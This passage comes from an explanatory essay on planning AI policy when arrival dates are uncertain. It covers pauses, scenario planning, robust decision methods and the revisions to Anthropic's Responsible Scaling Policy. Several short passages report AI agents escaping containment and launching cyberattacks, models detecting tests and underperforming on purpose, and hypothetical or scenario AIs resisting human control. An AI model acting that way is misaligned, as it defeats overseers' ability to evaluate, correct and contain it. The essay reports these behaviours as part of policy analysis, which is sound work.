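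Their proof does not give a number for the limit or explain how to enforce it, and they consider only one company. Competition creates a further problem, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes in a model of two companies racing each other. In that model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of what people can make safe. If AI is already past that level, a pause doesn't remove the risk, because the existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up. Suppose the risk starts at 2% a year and falls steadily to zero over a five-year pause. The chance of disaster during the pause is then

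1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 5%

A pause that started before AI passed the safe level would avoid this risk, but officials would then have less evidence that they needed one.

The best-known proposal for a pause is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this was premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is the weaker reason, since a risk can be worth avoiding even if it turns out well. The lessons are a stronger reason, because a pause is harder to justify if people would have learned little during it. But a six-month pause would only have delayed the lessons from larger models, and safety researchers might have used the time.

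### Evidence that nobody is collecting

In all these models except the last, evidence arrives without anyone looking for it. In reality, the companies that governments may want to regulate hold much of the evidence about AI. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how it did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. A government that waits without asking for this information may know no more in two years than it does now.

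Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, as they were in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. But people who ask for more evidence about AI aren't necessarily stalling. A simple test is whether they also support the rules that would produce that evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying AI risks, and argue that these should come before other regulation.

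Rules that produce evidence about AI risks are good candidates for early action because they are useful whether or not the danger is real. China, the European Union and the United States have started to introduce some, including requirements for safety evaluations and incident reports. But the evidence also has to arrive in time. Sarma and colleagues think that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

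Governments and companies can also decide separately for each risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms, but accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore addresses some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the AI capabilities involved. According to the paper, researchers should be able to foresee the deferred risks in time as long as safety research speeds up along with AI, a condition that is easy to forget once a risk has been set aside. In the worked example, waiting would look better if a safeguard designed today would prevent only 80% of the loss, because acting now would then cost 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16 instead of 10.

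### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the same problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People built their cities around driving before they began to worry about congestion and exhaust fumes.

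Collingridge didn't think better forecasts would solve this. He advised decision makers to assume they would make mistakes, and to prefer options that would let them detect mistakes quickly and correct them easily.

A company that follows this advice would offer a new model through its own servers before releasing the weights, so that it can see how people misuse the model and withdraw it if necessary. A legislature would give an untested rule an expiry date and pay somebody to measure its effects. Both can do this without knowing when AGI will arrive, but they need to decide in advance what finding would end the trial. Otherwise, they may keep waiting after they have learned enough.

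Flexibility has drawbacks that readers of Collingridge's advice can overlook. A company may not spend money complying with a rule that will probably expire in two years. A government that can easily tighten a limit can also easily relax it when companies complain. People also come to depend on hosted models, so withdrawing one may be much harder after a year than in its first week. Flexible options are still a sensible default, particularly when nobody knows which mistake is more likely.

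### When the proof comes too late

Waiting for evidence is useless if the only decisive evidence is the disaster itself. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive probably won't go away until it is upon us. By then, in his view, it will be too late for anything but knee-jerk reactions, so waiting in effect means choosing one of the least effective responses.

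He is probably right about the date, but governments can act on much less evidence. American officials changed their position within a month of Mythos, before any catastrophe and without knowing when AGI would arrive. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* told governments in September 2026 that AI agents had recently escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, contrary to their instructions. Incidents like these give people evidence about larger dangers while there is still time to respond.

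Other dangers may give little warning. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, and that in experiments some have deliberately done worse on tests. If an AI behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, the evidence would look reassuring until then.

Years without a warning are reassuring only if a real danger would probably have produced one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a type of AI is dangerous, and that a dangerous type would have an 80% chance of giving some warning within two years. Two years without a warning should then lower the estimate of danger from 30% to about 8%. If a dangerous type had a 10% chance of giving a warning instead, the estimate should fall only to about 28%.

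The worked example can include this problem. Let k be the chance that the danger, if real, causes its full loss of 100 before anyone recognises the evidence. With a late response that otherwise prevents 90% of the loss, the expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × [100k + 20(1 − k)]

This exceeds 10, the cost of acting now, when k is more than one in six. For a government that must first spend 2 on preparation, the threshold is one in twelve. So even a government confident of its ability to respond should not wait if it thinks it has a one in five chance of finding out too late.

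## Can a plan succeed without the forecast being right?

A government that cannot trust its forecast, and cannot wait for a better one, can look for a robust plan, which does acceptably well across many futures even if it is not the best plan in any of them. Some planners search for one by writing a few contrasting stories about the future and asking how a plan would fare in each. Others simulate thousands of futures on a computer and look for common features among those in which the plan fails.

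### From oil prices to AI

The oil company Shell made the story method famous in the early 1970s under the name scenario planning. Oil had been cheap for decades, and most of the industry expected it to stay cheap. Pierre Wack, who led the work, recalled in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that his team's first scenarios merely combined the obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. So the team worked out what business as usual would require. Wack thought it would take three miracles at once: companies would have to keep finding huge amounts of new oil, the producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or harsh winter could disturb supply.

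In October 1973 Arab producers began cutting their oil exports, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's managers had already thought about such a world, and by Wack's account they adjusted to it faster than their rivals did, without having needed to know when it would come. But this is one company's success, as told by the man who ran the exercise, and companies whose scenarios achieved nothing have little reason to write about them.

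The simplest of the recent AI scenario sets varies only the pace of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four paths, ranging from stalled progress to acceleration. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that the OECD did not think the evidence could rule out any of them. He used the four paths to design a system of AI governance for public bodies that is meant to stay usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up, but he acknowledges that he has not tested it.

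The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* varies whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one organisation or several control the most advanced systems. The think tank wrote five stories with two endings each so policymakers, especially in Europe, could test their policies against them.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures that differ in how capable AI is, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces and how far countries cooperate. In the mildest, Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system secretly resists human control. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so officials can add a policy and see what difference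 it would make. The office advises them to ask where their plan fails in each future and which changes would help in several of them.

The health department has tried this. It kept only the three futures with the most capable AI because it thought the health service's question was how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That choice looks reasonable after the mathematical results of autumn 2026, but it excluded Open Frontier, a future in which AI progress slows and security measures still struggle to contain the harm. A hospital's computer security could also fail in that future.

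Scenario sets also go out of date. In the Centre for Future Generations' slowest scenario, progress has flattened by late 2026, but AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis at that time. In the slowest British scenario, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that take an experienced person days. METR's November measurements suggest that the best models can already do that about half the time. Progress could still slow down, but officials who want to test a plan against a slow future now need an updated slow scenario.

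### What vivid details do to judgement

A detailed story can help people take a future seriously, but it can also make that future seem more likely than it is. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging it more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they describe an experiment with two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

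In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Imagining more ways for events to unfold led the experts to raise their probabilities, until the total for mutually exclusive outcomes exceeded 100%. Tetlock had hoped the exercise would make overconfident experts more open-minded. Instead it mostly affected the flexible thinkers, who had been his better forecasters, and made their estimates worse.

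Readers of the five British scenarios can check whether they are inflating the odds by adding up the probabilities they assign. Someone who gives each scenario a 40% chance after reading it has assigned 200% in total. Even if exactly one of them had to come true, she would need to halve every figure, and she would need to cut them further to leave room for futures that nobody wrote down. The check is harder because the Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios. The office chose not to estimate probabilities, which keeps inflated numbers out of the document, but readers will still form their own.

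Tetlock's result is a good reason not to estimate probabilities straight after reading a set of scenarios. It is a weaker objection to using scenarios to find a plan's weak points, because a plan that fails in some future fails there whether that future has a 5% or a 25% chance of happening.

### Writing out how a policy would work

The *AI 2027* team uses stories for this narrower purpose. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone recommending a policy test it by writing a plausible, step-by-step story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story is passing up an obvious chance to get what they want.

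One proposal is that governments should retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, as they did with earlier technologies. In a story where governments try this, AI automates office work and the office workers retrain for manual jobs. The writer then has to decide how many manual jobs there are, and how long automated researchers will take to build robots that can do them too. Similarly, someone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to write in their story what America does with its lead before China catches up.

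Some policies may matter little in a forecast scenario. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company must choose between using an AI it may not be able to trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. The *AI 2027* team doubts that a law making AI companies liable for damage would matter much at that point, but accepts that it could still help against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI.

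The team found a gap in its own plans this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. So it revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and this changed what it thought governments should do first.

Passing the test proves little, since a determined writer can usually find some path to success. The team compares the test to asking a builder for a blueprint, which exposes builders who have no idea how to put up a building but doesn't guarantee a good one. For a modest policy, the team suggests asking how much the writer had to change the future they expect before the policy made any difference.

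The question about incentives has a weakness, because leaders do not always follow their country's interests. A commenter gave Trump's tariffs as an example. A story in which every government is shrewd may mislead as badly as one in which every government is generous. The team thinks the biggest risk may be that writers become attached to the story they have written. It recommends writing many stories with different starting points, and a small group might manage ten.

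### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND use computers to generate thousands of possible futures in a method called Robust Decision Making. Planners normally agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes starting with a plan instead and searching for the futures in which it would fail.

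One of the largest applications is a study of the Colorado River that the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began in 2010. The river supplies water to nearly 40 million people and 4.5 million acres of farmland. A warmer climate may greatly reduce this supply, but nobody knows by how much.

The planners began by deciding what would count as failure, concentrating on two goals. An average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year had to flow from the upstream states to the downstream ones over any ten years. (An acre-foot would cover one acre to a depth of one foot.) The surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, also had to stay above 1,000 feet.

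Their starting plan was to keep managing the river as before. They tested it in a computer model of the river and its 12 reservoirs, month by month until 2060, in 23,508 futures. Each future combined a possible pattern of river flow, taken either from historical and prehistoric records or from climate models, with one of six scenarios for water demand and one of two for how the reservoirs would operate.

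They then searched the results for the conditions that separated failures from successes. For Lake Mead, two were enough. The plan was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also went through an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. This gave managers something definite to watch for. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so nobody had to trust a climate model to take them seriously.

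To repair the plan, the planners and the groups they consulted then assembled four packages of measures, including desalination, reuse of waste water, and conservation on farms and in cities. One package prioritized reliable supply and another prioritized the environment. A third contained every measure in either of those, and a fourth contained only the measures they shared. In the model, managers added the next measure on their list only when reservoir levels or recent flows dropped too low.

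Finally, the planners found that in futures where the river was shrinking, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the reliability and all-inclusive packages, but these cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost less, at $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year, but protected the lake less well. The smallest package left out the most controversial measures but could do less about shortages.

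Evan Bloom, who extended the study in 2015, compared plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out in a given future than the best plan for that future would have. Changing nothing led to high regret if the river ran low, as did building everything if it ran high. Adding measures as needed avoided both extremes, although managers still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found that if a severe decline in the river had about a 30% chance, the states would probably need something more drastic than any of the packages, such as water markets. The states have since gone ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret.

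A smaller case shows how much repair can achieve. RAND tested a Californian water agency's 2005 plan in 200 possible futures, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. Lempert and colleagues attribute these high costs to a combination of less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. If the agency kept the same plan but checked every five years for a growing shortage and responded to it, the number of these high-cost futures fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage of water from wet years reduced it only slightly further, to 25.

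All these results come from models. Nobody can repeat the same 50 years with a different plan to see whether the method led to a better choice. Its developers say it needs more extensive evaluation.

### A loss table for AI

Planners can make the same kind of comparison on paper. Suppose a government has three plans for transformative AI. The emergency plan immediately imposes strict controls and funds a crash programme of safety research. The gradual plan builds up expertise and rules over a decade. The staged plan starts the preparations that take longest now and gets the strict controls ready without imposing them. The invented figures below combine each plan's cost with the harm it fails to prevent.

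| Plan | Loss if AI arrives early | Middle | Late | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Gradual | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Staged | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The lowest loss in each future is 20, so a plan's regret is its loss minus 20. The staged plan isn't the best choice in any of the three futures, but its worst regret is the smallest of any plan. A government could choose it for that reason without estimating any probabilities. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret.

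A government that does have probabilities can check whether they would change its choice. Let p be the chance of early arrival, and suppose that middle and late arrival are equally likely. The expected losses are

- emergency plan: 20p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 30p
- gradual plan: 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p
- staged plan: 40p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 10p

The staged plan beats the gradual plan if p is above one in seven and beats the emergency plan if p is below one in two.

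| Chance of early arrival | Emergency | Gradual | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 | 28 | 31 |
| 20% | 44 | 36 | 32 |
| 40% | 38 | 52 | 34 |
| 60% | 32 | 68 | 36 |

Forecasters could double their estimate from 20% to 40%, then halve it a year later, and the government would have no reason to change its plan. Officials who disagreed about the estimate could start work without settling the disagreement.

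The range depends partly on how the remaining probability divides between middle and late arrival, because the emergency plan does worse if AI is late. The staged plan would be best up to a one in three chance of early arrival if late arrival were impossible, and up to three in five if middle arrival were impossible. The lower limit stays at one in seven either way.

Some disagreements still matter. If early arrival means top-expert AI before 2028, the *AI 2027* team's November estimates of its probability range from 35% to 65%. The staged plan is better below 50% and the emergency plan is better above it, so the government would have to decide which end of the range to believe, or look for a fourth plan.

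Better forecasts are still useful. With a 30% chance of early arrival, the staged plan has an expected loss of 33. A government that knew the date would choose the right plan and reduce that loss to 20, so perfect knowledge would be worth up to 13. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue in their review for RAND that planners who do not bet on a date still need good indicators of AI progress, because these show when a plan's assumptions have stopped being true.

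### Investments that help in every future

Sarma and colleagues also list investments that they expect to be valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technical approach:

- Governments can build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination.
- AI companies can invest in safety research and evaluation.
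- Research funders can pay for better forecasting methods and better measurements of AI's abilities.
- Investors can make sure that the market as a whole does not depend on one arrival date.

Most of these policies build skills and institutions that would remain useful if a different kind of AI replaced today's. Sarma and colleagues want decision makers to be open about which of their other policies depend on a forecast date.

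The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* contains a longer list for Europe, covering the next three years. It has 19 "no-regret" measures for any rate of progress and 12 more for futures in which AI keeps improving at its recent pace or faster. But the institute gives those futures a combined probability of 95%, and a plateau 5%. A government that believed these figures would have little reason to hold back the 12 conditional measures, unless they were very expensive.

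The label "no-regret" can also mislead, because a measure can be useful in every future without being enough in every future. Jack Clark had this worry about his own list of safe policies. A government that took only no-regret measures might in effect have chosen the gradual plan, with its loss of 100 if AI arrives early. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time. Their list is a good place to start, but a government also needs some measures that it will regret if AI arrives late.

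### Can anyone simulate superintelligence?

Most of this work on AI resembles Shell's scenarios more than the Colorado study. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues for testing AI strategies against several plausible futures, because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods have produced reliable predictions. Researchers have also proposed simulating how governments, AI companies and users behave, then testing policies in tens of thousands of futures, but they offered only a rough outline of such a model. Such simulations are difficult because nobody has a trusted model of superintelligence.

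In 1982, while the British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who ran its combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models existed to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions.

Robust Decision Making uses models to show what follows from different assumptions, and so which assumptions a plan depends on, even if nobody knows whether they are true. In 2016, Edmundo Molina-Perez used this method to test seven policies for spreading clean energy, another uncertain technology. He ran a fairly simple model of the world economy with 12 climate scenarios and 300 combinations of assumptions about technology. No policy worked in every case. When clean technology was slow to spread to poorer countries, usually none of the seven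 could meet both the climate target and the limit on costs. A government can use that finding without knowing how fast the technology will spread.

The answer is less convincing for superintelligence. Engineers broadly agree on how a reservoir fills, so they can vary the rainfall and trust the rest of the model. Nobody knows the equivalent facts about superintelligence. Running a model many times also does not correct a mistake in its structure. Ten thousand runs of the first *AI 2027* timelines model, each with different inputs, would all have contained its mistake about research speed.

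Planners can avoid part of the problem by modelling what they understand. Helgeson describes a study of Boston's water supply that began with the reservoirs instead of a climate forecast. The analysts sorted combinations of temperature and rainfall into two groups, according to whether the system could meet demand in at least 95% of years. A government planning an AI testing laboratory could similarly start from how long it takes to staff and equip one. It doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to see that if this takes three years, the plan fails in every future where the government needs the laboratory within two.

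Another method, Assumption-Based Planning, needs no computer. RAND developed it to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions that would ruin the plan if they were wrong, and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each, they look for ways to make failure less likely and ways to limit the damage. For instance, a plan to control AI by inspecting data centres depends on the assumption that advanced AI will continue to need large ones. A government could prepare for that assumption to fail by also strengthening its defences against cyberattacks.

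### Who chooses the futures?

The people who choose the futures used to compare plans can unintentionally decide which plan does best. To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that might shape AI and cut them to nine, each of which either happens or does not, giving 512 (2⁹) combinations. The think tank discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

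The paper left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, although not because they were considered unlikely. The aim was to focus on misuse, which seemed more relevant to policymakers, and to keep the number of stories manageable. But using the stories to test a ban on releasing such models will make the ban look better than it should, because the stories include disasters the ban might prevent but no future in which it would bring no such benefit.

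Simulating every combination helps because analysts don't have to guess which ones matter. Lempert and colleagues give an example from 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office both concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that after a large attack, Congress would give nothing to property owners without insurance. RAND's analysts instead tried every level of compensation from nothing to 100%, along with thousands of combinations of 16 other uncertain factors. They found the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, and Congress renewed it.

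But analysts still choose which factors to include and the range for each. In the AI loss table, deleting the early column makes the gradual plan best in every remaining future. The list of plans can also change how plans rank, at least under minimax regret. Suppose someone proposes a reckless plan that loses nothing if AI arrives early and 200 otherwise. Although no sensible government would choose it, it lowers the lowest possible loss for early arrival from 20 to 0. That raises the staged plan's worst regret from 20 to 40, the same as the emergency plan's, even though neither of those plans has changed.

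Planners can publish the futures and plans they rejected and let critics add their own before anyone makes a decision. If a plan still does acceptably well under the future its opponents consider most damaging to it, its supporters have a much stronger case.

### The price of robustness, and the return of probabilities

A robust plan is usually worse than the plan best suited to the future that arrives. If AI is not early, the staged plan costs 10 more than the gradual plan, and the government would have to defend that expense to voters who could see no benefit from it. Whether the expense is justified depends on the chance of early arrival. If that chance were only 1%, the staged plan's expected loss would be 30.1 and the gradual plan's 20.8. Minimax regret would still select the staged plan, because the rule does not weight futures by their probability.

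A planner who refuses to use probabilities still relies on them, because leaving a future out of the table has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Comparing plans by counting their failures also relies on probabilities. The Californian water plan failed in about 120 of 200 cases, but this does not mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because the cases covered a range of assumptions with no estimate of how likely each one was. Anyone who prefers a plan with 25 failures to one with 30, just because 25 is fewer, is treating all the cases as about equally likely.

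Helgeson observes that many of these methods have no clear rule for choosing a plan. They are mainly ways of structuring a decision so that people consider better options and ask more useful questions about them. The Boston analysts needed only the probability that the climate would be too dry, instead of a probability for every possible climate. However, this meant they had to group slight shortages with severe ones.

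This still helps, because people who cannot agree on an exact probability can often agree on a range. If a minister's advisers put the chance of early arrival anywhere between 20% and 45%, the staged plan has the lowest expected loss whichever of them is right. If their estimates run from 5% to 80%, each of the three plans is best for some part of that range, and the minister has to find a better plan or decide whom to believe.

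## When should a plan change, and who decides?

A minister who cannot tell which adviser to believe can adopt an adaptive plan, which means taking a first step now and agreeing in advance on what would change the next one. Some of the best-developed examples come from flood defence, where engineers have to build walls that will be in use for longer than any sea-level forecast is reliable.

### Routes along the Thames

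Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues described a method for making adaptive plans in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners list their possible actions and work out the conditions in which each would stop meeting its goal. A sea wall, for example, might be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 cm. A forecast of fast rise may put that in 2060 and a forecast of slow rise in 2100, but the wall's limit is 50 cm either way.

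The planners then draw something like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends where the action stops working, with stations where people can change to another line. Some changes rule out others. If a town builds houses behind the wall, it can no longer give that land back to the river. Planners therefore choose a first action partly for the options it keeps open. They also decide which signals to watch, and how early a signal must come to leave time for the switch.

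The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, applies this thinking to London. It assumed the sea would rise by about 90 cm this century, but the agency also looked for options that could cope with as much as 2.7 metres. London would first maintain and raise its existing defences, then choose between improving the Thames Barrier, which closes against high tides, and building a new barrier downstream by about 2070. The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls, how often the Barrier closes and building on the flood plain. It checks them about every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

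The moment to start work depends on the lead time:

level at which to start = level at which the defence fails − (yearly rise × years needed to replace it)

Suppose a sea wall will fail once the sea has risen by 50 cm, and a new wall takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, work must start when the rise reaches 30 cm. If it rises by 1.5 cm a year, work must start at 20 cm. In 2023, after the first full review of its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, from 2065 to 2050, but kept the rest of the plan.

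The signals used to trigger a change of plan can be misleading. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than usual, but 41 of those closures were to reduce river flooding after heavy rain. If a rule had required a new barrier after 50 closures in a year, one wet winter would have triggered billions of pounds of spending.

### Lead times when the signal doubles

The same calculation is much less forgiving for AI, because the signals grow exponentially. If a measure of AI's ability doubles at a steady rate,

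level at which to start = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before AI can complete projects that take a person six months, or 26 working weeks. Suppose also that AI's time horizon, the length of the projects it can complete, doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April. If the safeguard takes a year to build, the horizon will double three times in that year, so work must begin when the horizon is an eighth of the dangerous level, or about three weeks. One check of METR's figures suggested that measured horizons could be 2.3 times too short. To allow for that, work should begin when the measured horizon is about a week and a half. The best models had reached about a week by November, so the government would have roughly two months to start.

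If a safeguard takes three years to set up, as a new inspectorate might, the length of tasks AI can do would double nine times before it was ready. The government should therefore have begun in the summer of 2025, when AI could do tasks of about two hours. Few people would have accepted a two-hour coding task as a reason to set up an inspectorate. Planners who wait for an alarming signal will usually start slow measures too late, so they should either start them without a trigger or find ways to shorten them.

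### The beliefs a plan rests on

A list of signals shows when an action is becoming less effective, but a plan can also fail because one of its assumptions was false. In Assumption-Based Planning, a RAND method developed by James Dewar and colleagues, planners therefore also write down a signpost for each assumption that could ruin the plan if it failed. A signpost is an event that would show the assumption is failing.

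If a treaty assumes that advanced AI needs large data centres, a good signpost for revising it would be a small company matching a leading model with a hundredth of the hardware. "Progress in efficiency" would be a poor signpost, because there is always some progress and nobody could say how much was enough to justify a revision.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have built their safety policies around a simpler trigger, which is a measured capability. In an if-then commitment, a company agrees to adopt a named safeguard if its model has a certain capability. For example, if a model can seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company must block such requests and protect the model from theft before releasing it. People who expect that capability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 can agree to the same commitment today.

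Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last, and left the higher levels largely undefined. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic first used its third-level safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution, although it was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

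Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The reasons it gave in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) read much like a late exercise in Assumption-Based Planning.

| What Anthropic had hoped in 2023 | What it had found by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests would show when a model crossed a threshold | Models passed the quick biology tests, but longer studies were ambiguous and finished after stronger models had appeared |
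| Crossing a threshold would help to persuade others of the danger | Its own uncertainty made for a weak public case |
| Governments would be ready to help with the hardest safeguards | Government action had been slow, and politics had turned towards competitiveness |
| It could meet the earlier requirements alone | It could, at reasonable cost, but the highest level might be impossible alone |

For the last point, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest security standard for AI models "currently not possible". If the company had published a signpost for each of these hopes in 2023, readers could have seen them fail one at a time. They could also have asked in 2024 what Anthropic would do if governments never acted.

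### How Anthropic's promise changed

In its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did, although Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic had already reserved the option to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them.

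The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision since 2023. These are the main ones.

| Date | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no tests fixed in advance | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; the company must argue that a model is well short of each threshold |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | New threshold for weapons development |
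| May 2025 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | The strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap of goals, outside review of the most capable models |
| April 2026 | | An oversight trust may request outside review and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Fewer staff must see complete risk reports; one way of crossing the AI research threshold no longer counts | Anthropic must disclose when it has cut something from a public report |

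Some of the loosening has a good explanation. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams rush, and Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that one round was three days late. It said it left out insiders because the weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which few employees could affect by stealing the model. That argument may be right, but the company made it in the month it first had to meet the standard.

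The February rewrite was a much larger change. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of other developers from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its roadmap goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

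Some of Anthropic's promises remain firm. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match them or wait. But Anthropic itself judges whether either situation applies, and in a close race it may never have clear evidence of a lead.

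GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a mixed review of Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, and it values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

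The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, meaning two years of progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

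In a change that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic restricted the threshold so that it is not met if AI's help, however large, merely offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress and keeps the overall pace steady. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, because a steady pace does not suggest that progress is about to run away. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

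The measured acceleration was just below the twofold line. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's public report put it at less than twofold, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the line by July. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, read its later findings and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had crossed it by November.

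Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe these risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

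When measurements lag, it is right to act on the expectation that a trigger will be met, just as a flood agency starts work before the wall fails. But outsiders cannot check this expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR could not discuss the company's forecasts for future models.

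Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to carrying out its own plans, such as keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for threats. The harder measures, including security strong enough to stop leading states, are recommendations for the industry.

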